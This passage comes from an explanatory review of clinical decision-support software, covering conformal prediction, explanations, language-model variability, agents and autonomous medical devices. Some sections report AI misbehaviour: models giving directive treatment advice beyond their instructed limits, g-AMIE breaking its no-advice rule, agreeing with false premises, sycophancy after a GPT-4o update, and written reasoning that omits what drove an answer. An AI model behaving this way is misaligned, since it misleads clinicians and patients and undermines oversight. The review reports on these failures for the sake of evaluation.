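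Deferral depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. If a patient's record wrongly lists "no known allergies", that entry gives the model no signal to defer. Deferring some cases also doesn't settle who is accountable for the rest. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that training a model to defer doesn't transfer clinical responsibility.

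### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers in place of one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses. Suppose a model sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, heart failure and clear lungs, and gives each label a probability. The developer takes *n* earlier X-rays that the model didn't learn from and scores each by how badly the model did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The developer then chooses the permitted error rate, *α*, and sets the threshold at the *k*-th smallest score, where

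*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new X-ray, the set contains every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set includes any label with a probability of at least 25%. When the model gives a new X-ray 60% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 10% for clear lungs, the set is pneumonia and heart failure, and a doctor has to decide between them. When it gives pneumonia 90%, the set contains only pneumonia.

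The proof starts by ranking the new patient's score among the 99 old ones. If she is the same kind of patient as the others, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that the order in which the patients came carries no information. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it is any good, though a poor model produces larger sets.

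In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tested conformal prediction on a model that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. The model made 14 errors on 794 biopsies by itself, but only one with conformal prediction, which flagged 175 biopsies (22%) as too uncertain to call. The 794 biopsies came from the same laboratory and scanner as the ones the model had learned from. Using samples of 10 to 49 biopsies, the method could also detect that biopsies from elsewhere differed from those the model had learned from, which might be its most practical use.

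A 90% guarantee covers all the label sets together, including those with two or three labels, which are more likely to contain the right one. If half of the X-rays get a single label, up to 20% of those labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A hospital that accepts single labels without review and sends the rest to a doctor would need to check the error rate among single labels separately.

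### Guarantees that hold on average

Calibration, deferral and conformal prediction all rely on new cases resembling past ones, so dataset shift weakens all three. Suppose a hospital opens a cancer centre, and many of its new patients have abnormal blood counts because of chemotherapy. Patients with a stated sepsis risk of 20% might now develop it only 10% of the time. The model may also be confident about patients unlike any in its training data, in which case it won't defer. With conformal prediction, the new patients are no longer equally likely to land in each of the 100 places, and if the model is less accurate for them, the sets will miss the right answer more than 10% of the time. Someone can recalibrate the model on recent patients, but only after the hospital has treated enough of them and confirmed their diagnoses.

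Even without a shift, an average can hide a much lower success rate in one group of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a chronic lung disease, and the sets contain the right label for 855 of the other 900 patients but for only 45 of these 100. The software still meets its 90% guarantee overall, but its sets miss the right label for 55 of the 100 patients with lung disease. The developer can set a separate threshold for each group if there are enough past cases. With fewer than nine in a group, the formula for a 90% guarantee requires the software to list every possible label.

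*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) found a failure of this kind in emergency departments. The study used records of 78,475 visits to predict which patients would need admission three hours after they arrived. One updated model kept the old inputs, such as age and heart rate, and the other also used laboratory results for patients who had them. Each produced an alert list of the 20% of patients at highest risk.

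Overall, the model that used laboratory results found more of the patients who needed admission than the model that didn't. But it listed only 4.2% of those who had no results yet, compared with 18.8% for the other model. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Doctors order tests mainly for people who look ill, so patients without results are less sick on average, and they had to compete for places on the list with tested patients whose scores had risen. Measured calibration improved, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have missed this problem.

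Siddappa and colleagues tried eight remedies. The best one left the model unchanged and used separate alert thresholds for patients with and without blood test results, which restored most or all of the lost alerts with almost no drawback. They suggest that a method related to conformal prediction could set such thresholds with a guarantee, but nobody has yet done this for their problem. The remedy is simple once someone has noticed the affected group. Hospitals can check age, sex and race from a standard list, but most people wouldn't think to list patients who haven't had a blood test yet.

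### Do explanations make errors foreseeable?

Calibration and the other methods measure how often a model is wrong, while explanation methods are meant to show what its answer depends on. For a risk score, a common method calculates how much each input raises or lowers the patient's score from the average. If the average score is 10 and this patient's is 30, the display might assign 12 points to her fast heart rate, 9 to her white cell count and −1 to her age. One way to calculate these contributions is with Shapley values, which are found by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each changes the score. For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer most.

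The best argument for explanations is that they have exposed faults in models. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues examined models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the models relied partly on marks outside the lungs, such as the letters that technicians place on the film. Because those marks differ between hospitals, anyone who saw the explanations could predict that the models would do badly elsewhere, and they did.

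The critics doubt the explanations themselves. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some heat-map methods produce nearly the same picture after the model's parameters are replaced with random numbers, so the picture can't show what the model learned. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanations can help developers examine a model's general behaviour but are unreliable for a single patient, and that thorough testing protects patients better. The experiment with highlighted X-rays supports them, because most clinicians failed to notice that a biased model was using irrelevant areas.

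Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for important decisions. An explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, she argued, because if it were, it could replace the model. In a well-known example, Caruana and colleagues (2015) built a readable model of the risk of death from pneumonia and saw that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Doctors could find this error before it hurt anyone because they could see it in the model.

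Epic's sepsis model complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models. The first version was an interpretable type of model, but it was proprietary, so outsiders had to test it to find its weaknesses. A doctor who could see that an antibiotic order had raised a patient's score would have known that the score reflected a colleague's suspicion of sepsis. The second version is harder to interpret and considerably more accurate, but it also had better labels and local tuning, so its accuracy doesn't show that an opaque method was necessary.

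Some philosophers think a doctor can accept a model's answer without understanding the model, as long as the model is demonstrably reliable. Hatherley objects that reliability depends on which patients are included. A model may do better than doctors across a whole population but worse for people with a certain disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Updating the model makes this problem worse, because the evidence of reliability comes from the old version.

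Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to depend on the learned model as little as possible, and recommend surrounding it with simpler software that engineers can check in the traditional way. In the antibiotic adviser, a learned model could rank the drugs while a hand-written rule removes every penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy. The doctor can rely on that rule without knowing anything about the ranking. Such a safeguard is much harder to build for a sepsis score, because a simple rule that could detect wrong scores would almost be able to diagnose sepsis itself.

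## Can a language model be an assistant in the classical sense?

A hand-written rule can remove every penicillin from a learned model's ranking because the ranking is a list of named drugs. A language model answers in free text, so it might name amoxicillin, use a brand name or recommend "the usual first choice for pneumonia", and no simple rule will catch every version. The answer might also include a diagnosis, a comment on the patient's potassium and a suggestion to send her home, even if the doctor asked only about antibiotics.

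Free text therefore makes it harder for a doctor to know in advance what the software will do. The software's output becomes less repeatable, its behaviour less bounded and its errors less foreseeable, though to different degrees. Engineers can restore some of what is lost.

### The same question, different answers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a fragment other than the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model has written "The best drug for this patient is" and assigns 60% to amoxicillin, 30% to doxycycline and 10% to everything else, treated here as a single option.

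| Temperature | Amoxicillin | Doxycycline | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

A low temperature makes the answer nearly repeatable when one option is much more probable than the others. It does much less when the options are close. If two drugs start at 51% and 49%, a temperature of 0.1 only moves them to about 60% and 40%, so two doctors with identical patients could easily get different recommendations. Doctors are probably more likely to ask for advice when the choice is close than when it is obvious.

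Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely fragment, it often gives different answers to the same question. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. A small difference in rounding can change a close choice between two words, and everything after that word may differ. When the team rewrote the arithmetic so that group size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A developer who controls the servers can therefore make a model's answers repeatable, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't.

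The quality of a language model's advice can vary between answers, which matters more than differences in wording. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, grades answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% on average, but its score fell by roughly a third when the testers generated 16 answers to each conversation and counted only the worst. In 2024, Heston and Lewis ran GPT-4 five times on simulated patients with chest pain, and a majority of the runs agreed on the type of diagnosis only 56% of the time.

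### Does the model stay within its limits?

Developers usually set a language model's limits by writing instructions, such as "offer options and leave the decision to the doctor". In 2025, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether this works. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that doesn't count as a medical device and told the models to follow them. Both models did so when asked about preventive care. In emergencies, they often gave a specific diagnosis or told the user what treatment to give, which is the kind of output the FDA regulates. Some of the treatments were suitable for a bystander to give, such as aspirin for a suspected heart attack, but others were suitable only for trained clinicians.

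In an emergency, a chatbot that gave a balanced list of options might be worse than one that told the clinician what to do. But directive answers create a problem for the manufacturer, because the model then departs from its stated intended use when clinicians have the least time to review its output.

A chatbot that gives directive advice can also be wrong. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for the public, on 60 written cases with 16 variations of each. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of the cases that physicians considered emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

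### Changes in wording

Doctors can learn that a model is unreliable for patients with poor kidney function, but they have a much harder time learning that it is unreliable for patients whose messages contain typing errors.

In a 2025 study, Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, for example by adding extra spaces, typing errors, hesitant phrases or colourful language. They then asked four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or have further tests. The altered messages made the models 7–9% more likely to recommend managing the problem at home. Colourful language had the largest effect.

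A model's recommendations can also change with the description of the patient. In another 2025 study, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's social description, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQ patients six to seven times as often as physicians thought appropriate. Such an error is foreseeable once someone has measured it, but there is no obvious limit to the number of descriptions and phrasings to test.

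In a British experiment with 1,298 members of the public, Bean and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot gave opposite advice to two people who described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. A doctor would probably describe the symptoms better than these participants, who weren't clinicians, but a hurried doctor also leaves things out.

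### False premises

A language model can also go along with a user's mistake. In 2025, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write messages telling patients to avoid a brand-name drug because of a new side effect and take the generic version instead. The request made no sense, because the two were the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the message all 50 times, even though they could match the brand names with the generic ones. When the researchers told them that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drug, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the time.

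Omar and colleagues planted one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, in each of 300 clinical cases. Six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50–82% of their answers. A warning in the instructions cut the overall rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers more repeatable, made no significant difference to the rate.

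These experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones very likely do better. Still, a doctor who asks for a second opinion often wants to know whether her premise is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's input can make a model's recommendations better or worse. If a colleague has wrongly typed "no known allergies" into the notes of the woman with pneumonia, a model that relies on the notes will support prescribing the amoxicillin.

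### Invented facts and invented reasons

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements with no basis in the patient's record or in medicine. The best evidence from a working clinic comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which a clinician had requested GPT-4o's advice. They found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the answers (3.4%).

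The individual errors are more instructive than the rate. The model expanded "FGC" in one note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In another case it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, when the note didn't mention hydration at all. A local clinician would notice the first two errors at once, but could catch the third only by remembering that nobody had checked the patient's hydration.

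Asking the model for its reasons doesn't necessarily help. MYCIN's explanations came from a record of the rules it had used, but a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning omitted something that had determined the answer. It may still be worth a doctor's time to check such an argument on its merits, but she can't treat it as an account of how the software reached its conclusion, so it does little to help her predict when the software will next be wrong.

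### When the version changes

What a doctor learns about a model's habits applies to one version of it. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of a model, both called GPT-4. The score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and about 12% of the answers changed.

Such changes are hard to spot in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI later said its standard tests had looked good and it had no specific test for this fault before release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A more agreeable model would fail a doctor who wants it to criticize her plan, and it might do so without showing an error message.

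A hospital can ask for a dated version of the model that doesn't change, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. It could also rerun a set of stored cases before each switch to a new version, as Myers did with INTERNIST-1. That takes more work with free text, because the new answers will all be worded differently and someone has to judge which differences matter. Truhn and Kather (2026) argue in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* that hospitals should manage model updates much as they manage their lists of approved drugs, with testing and a traceable approval for each change.

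The FDA's change control plans may not fit these models well. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, point out that the plans suit changes a manufacturer can describe beforehand, but a general model's behaviour can shift in ways nobody planned. A company that builds an antibiotic adviser on someone else's model may not know what its supplier changed.

### Sources and fixed formats

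Retrieval is the most popular way to make answers checkable, and Prof Valmed and CORA use it to answer from guidelines and other texts. In principle, this restores some of what MYCIN offered, since the doctor can open the cited guideline and see whether it supports the advice.

The citations are less reliable than they look. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked whether the sources that several models cited for medical answers supported those answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Truhn and Kather describe the same faults in systems that use a curated collection, which is an easier test than web search. A model may attribute a sentence to the wrong source, go beyond what the source supports or confuse two drugs with similar names. They want the software to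 show the doctor the source passage before the recommendation.

Restricting the output format is a better way to bound the model's behaviour. Constrained decoding blocks any fragment of text that would break a set format, so the answer has to contain, for example, a drug name from an approved list and a dose in milligrams. This solves the problem with the penicillin rule, because ordinary software can check a drug in its own field against the patient's recorded allergies. It can also reject an implausible dose. The format doesn't ensure that the choice of drug is correct or that a free-text explanation is true.

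Developers can also narrow the subject. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, tried a system built around Kenya's newborn care protocols at two public facilities. A hazard analysis of newborn care is manageable, unlike one that covers everything a doctor might ask. However, the developer gives up much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

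### A checker in the background

Penda's clinics have tried three kinds of decision support in turn, starting with hand-written decision trees for common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, helped by other improvements at the time. But the trees covered too few of patients' problems.

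The second was the button that called up GPT-4o's advice. The physicians who reviewed this advice checked it for invented facts and harmful recommendations. They found harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 answers, mostly inappropriate drugs or overlooked diagnoses, and considered 37 of these a major concern. In 67 of the 115 cases (58%), at least part of the harmful advice ended up in the final record. By contrast, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of all consultations, although most of its advice was good. The reviewers found no patient who came to harm.

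The third version, AI Consult 2.0, runs in the background. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a colour:

- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before she continues.

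This is a critiquing system like those of the 1980s, except that the clinician no longer has to describe the patient to a separate program. It also restores part of the classical arrangement, because the output is limited to a set of colours, the clinician forms her own plan first, and she can't be persuaded by a model that shows her nothing. In the later randomised trial, the developers set the temperature to 0.1, fixed the output format and kept a record of each version of the instructions.

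Most of the difficulty was in deciding when to interrupt. At first the model gave red alerts for incomplete patient histories. The alerts were reasonable, but no clinician in a busy clinic could have addressed them all, so the developers relaxed the threshold. Advice also came too late if it arrived when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the plan and didn't want to take it back.

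Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had the tool. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. The tool was designed to interrupt rarely, but it was still interrupting about a third of visits. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

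In *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (NPR, 2026), a clinician describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she said she would otherwise have missed.

The randomised trial was a stricter test than the comparison of notes. The Gates Foundation funded it and the health organisation PATH sponsored it, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better notes and plans did not lead to significantly fewer treatment failures. The adjusted estimate from Agweyu and colleagues was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure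 rate, which would be a large effect for any software. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The experts who judged the safety of the advice in that trial looked at red alerts, so they couldn't say how often a green tick appeared beside a mistake. A tick, like an unmarked mammogram, could persuade a clinician that there is nothing to find.

A trial in Nigeria suggests another reason to be cautious about treating better notes as a sign of better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which,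 saw little or no improvement. A model that reads only the notes can make them more consistent with each other and with the guidelines, but it can't correct for what the health worker failed to observe.

### A history-taker whose plan a physician approves

In the other main design, the software talks to the patient and a physician makes the decision afterwards. Google has tested this with AMIE, a language model system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a restricted version, g-AMIE, that may ask questions but must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice. A second model checks each message for advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the message up to three times. When the conversation ends, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts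 a message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation, edit the note and the message, and then either send the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, two groups of clinicians worked under the same restrictions.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians early in their careers |
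|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no personal advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseeing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE followed the restriction in 54 of its 60 conversations, about the same rate as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. That is well short of a guarantee, even with a second model devoted to enforcing the restriction. Physicians broke it most often, probably because telling patients what is wrong with them is a large part of their normal job. The test wasn't quite fair to any of the clinicians, who don't usually work this way.

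The physicians' edits are more worrying. They improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13, so in the earlier model's terms, review introduced more diagnostic errors than it corrected. Independent experts thought the physician's final decision was appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In the other half, the usual problem was that she hadn't edited the notes properly. Oversight took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study, but some of that saving may have come from not checking enough.

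In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adult patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, described as topics to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. Eight weeks later, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

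The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and it had no comparison group. If a dangerous failure occurred once in every 100 conversations, a study of this size would still have a 37% chance of including none. Having a physician watch every chat also saves no time. Google is now running a larger randomised study with the virtual care company Included Health, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

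*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the largest trial so far, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. A chatbot called PreA questioned patients for about three and a half minutes and gave the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot alone than for those who hadn't used it (3.14 minutes on average versus 4.41). Patients who used it also found communication with the doctor easier.

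In China, the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, but they then met the patient and could ask about an allergy or notice that the story didn't fit. Such a quick reading would be alarming if it were the whole review, as it might be for a physician approving g-AMIE's plans from a queue. Approval after a face-to-face visit is much stronger oversight than approval of a document alone, even if both look the same in a hospital's policy.

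### When the assistant drafts the order

A language model becomes a software agent when developers let it plan several steps and use other programs. It might look up a patient's kidney function, calculate a dose, search the guidelines and place a draft order in the hospital's system. According to Truhn and Kather, software that finds passages and drafts text for a person to sign helps with paperwork. Once it writes data into the record or proposes orders the system can carry out, it starts to look like a medical device.

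A draft order does nothing until a doctor signs it, so drafting orders seems to be assistive use. But suppose an agent prepares 12 orders for the woman with pneumonia, covering drugs, fluids, blood tests and a scan, with one button to sign them all. If each order has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is about 78%, so more than a fifth of such bundles would contain a mistake. The doctor would usually have to find it among 11 correct orders, and signing them all is easier than checking each one.

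The agent has also chosen which results to look up and which to ignore, and the doctor never sees those choices. If it missed an old letter that mentions a penicillin reaction, nothing in the draft shows that the letter exists. Some agents also start work without a request, for instance when a new blood result arrives, so the doctor may be approving the answer to a question she didn't ask.

The line blurs even more when an agent writes to the record. Suppose the woman says in her admission interview that she isn't allergic to anything "except that one antibiotic years ago", and an agent summarising the interview leaves out the exception and enters "none known" in the allergy field. No one has ordered a drug yet, but the hand-written rule that removes penicillins relies on that field, as do the pharmacy's alerts and the next doctor. Because the entry takes effect as soon as other software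 relies on it, this is autonomous use by the definition used here, even if a doctor signs every prescription.

For this reason, permission to write matters as much as permission to order. Truhn and Kather recommend labelling anything an agent adds with the question it was answering, the sources and tools it used, the model's version and an estimate of its confidence. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add that agents need restricted permissions and ways to recover from errors and pass problems to a person. For the allergy field, the simplest safeguard may be to let the agent propose an entry but never save one, and to have a nurse confirm it with the patient. That would work for a few important fields, but if staff had to confirm every line an agent wrote, they would soon approve them without checking.

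### Human advisers vary too

Doctors have always taken advice from colleagues who would fail most of these tests, so it would be odd to reject a language model for being as variable as the people it advises. In 2017, Jackson and colleagues reported that pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, gave the same diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia, an abnormality that can precede cancer. Colleagues also misremember facts, go along with a confident referral and give reasons that may not be their real ones.

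The comparison has limits. A doctor knows from long experience that a colleague at the end of a night shift may be careless and that a surgeon may recommend surgery too readily, but she would be very surprised if extra spaces in a message changed either one's advice. In follow-up work to Gourabathina's study, the researchers found that the altered messages did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. Colleagues also tend to make different mistakes from one another, but if thousands of doctors consult the same version of a model, a single fault can reach all of their patients in the same week.

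The stronger reply is that patients care whether the advice is right, not whether the doctor could have predicted it. Whether accuracy should matter more than predictability depends on how much checking the doctor can do. Suppose a language model makes 20 errors in 1,000 prescriptions, with no visible pattern, while an older rule-based adviser makes 40, all among 100 patients with poor kidney function. The doctors have time to work out 100 prescriptions themselves, and they get 5% of those wrong.

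| | Errors by the software | How the doctors use their time | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20, scattered | They redo 100 prescriptions chosen at random | About 23 |
| Rule-based adviser | 40, all in kidney patients | They redo the 100 kidney patients' prescriptions | 5 |

The rule-based adviser makes twice as many errors but is far safer to work with, because the doctors know where to look for them. With the language model, the doctors' random checks remove about two errors and add five. A better language model that made only 3 errors in 1,000 would outperform the rule-based adviser without any checking, and random checks would make its results worse.

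So accuracy can matter more than predictability, provided someone has measured it on the right patients, with the wording real users type, and on the version now in use. Few studies so far meet all these conditions. Even when they are met, accuracy does not make a model an assistant in the classical sense. If a model is safe because it is almost always right, its safety comes from testing and monitoring, and the doctor's signature adds little.

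## Where has autonomous clinical software been accepted, and on what terms?

Machines have treated patients without a doctor's signature for more than 40 years, but only in a few narrow tasks. A program may not need the signature if it adds little to the program's safety.

### Devices that can't wait for a doctor

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart through a wire and delivers a shock when it detects a lethal rhythm. Surgeons first put one in a patient in 1980. A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers without pumping, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds, so nobody has time to review the decision to shock. The cardiologist instead sets in advance the heart rate at which the device should act and how long it should wait.

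Those settings affect both unnecessary treatment and survival. In 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues reported a trial that gave 1,500 patients one of three settings. Under the conventional setting, which let the device act from 170 beats a minute, 20% of patients received treatment for a rhythm that didn't call for it, compared with 4% when the device acted only from 200 beats a minute. Deaths were also lower with the higher threshold, at 3.2% compared with 6.6%. The devices in both groups followed their rules, but the conventional rule was worse and applied to every patient given that setting.

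The defibrillators on the walls of airports and offices are effectively autonomous, even though a bystander usually has to press a button before the shock. The bystander can't read a heart rhythm and presses the button because the device says to, so the patient's safety depends on the device's accuracy. Under the American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals, these devices should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and withhold the shock from more than 99% of people with a normal rhythm.

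People with type 1 diabetes can wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, with software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. In a 2019 trial of 168 people, Sue Brown and colleagues found that such a system raised patients' time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71% of the day, while the comparison group stayed at 59%, an adjusted difference of about 2.6 hours a day. Too much insulin can kill, so the software works within dose limits, and the pump returns to a preset rate if the sensor stops sending readings. Patients still have to enter their meals, because the sensor detects a rise in glucose too late for the insulin to keep up.

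All these devices work from a few measured signals, and none has to work out what is wrong from a patient's own account. Engineers can list most of the ways the signals go wrong, and Fox expected hazard analysis to work best for software of this kind.

### A diagnosis in the primary care clinic

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. The software then gives an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, unless the photographs are too poor to use.

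Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues tested it at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The company locked the software before the trial. The people taking the photographs had no experience of this work and received four hours of training. For comparison, professional photographers took wider images and three-dimensional scans, which an independent centre in Wisconsin graded. In advance, the researchers had set pass marks of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software finds) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). They could compare the software's results with the centre's grades for 819 people.

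| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| **Total** | **198** | **621** |

Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software therefore passed, but it missed about one in eight of the patients who should have seen a specialist.

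An error rate that would be alarming in a defibrillator is tolerable in retinopathy screening because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should have another test within a year, while a false alarm leads to a specialist visit. Many patients with diabetes also never get a specialist's examination. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues reported a trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an examination within six months. If these completion rates and the software's 87% detection rate held for 100 patients with retinopathy, the software would find 87 of them, while a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22.

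The software checks for only one condition, though, while an eye specialist might also notice glaucoma or a tumour. A patient who takes "test again in 12 months" to mean that her eyes are healthy has misunderstood the result.

### Reporting only the normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes the final report on a chest X-ray if its confidence that nothing is abnormal exceeds a threshold, and defers every other image to a radiologist. The threshold is set so that the software keeps only its easiest cases. When a hospital adopts ChestLink, Oxipit first tests it on the hospital's past images. Radiologists then check its reports for a time before it reports alone.

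In 2023, Plesner and colleagues estimated how autonomous software would have handled X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists had classified 1,100 of the images as abnormal, and the software identified 1,090 of these, or 99.1%. In their original reports, radiologists had identified only 72% of the abnormal images, although many of the abnormalities they left out were minor.

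The result looks less impressive for patients whose images the software would have cleared. Of those 130 images, 10 were abnormal, or about one in 13, though only one of the abnormalities was critical. The software would also have saved the radiologists little work, because the 130 images were only 8.5% of the total. Most patients in the study had abnormal X-rays, and the software would save more work in a clinic with healthier patients.

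### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

A chatbot in Utah now renews prescriptions, a much less tightly defined task than reading an image. Utah's regulatory sandbox lets the state waive rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, signed an agreement in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026. For $4, a resident can ask to renew any of about 190 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression.

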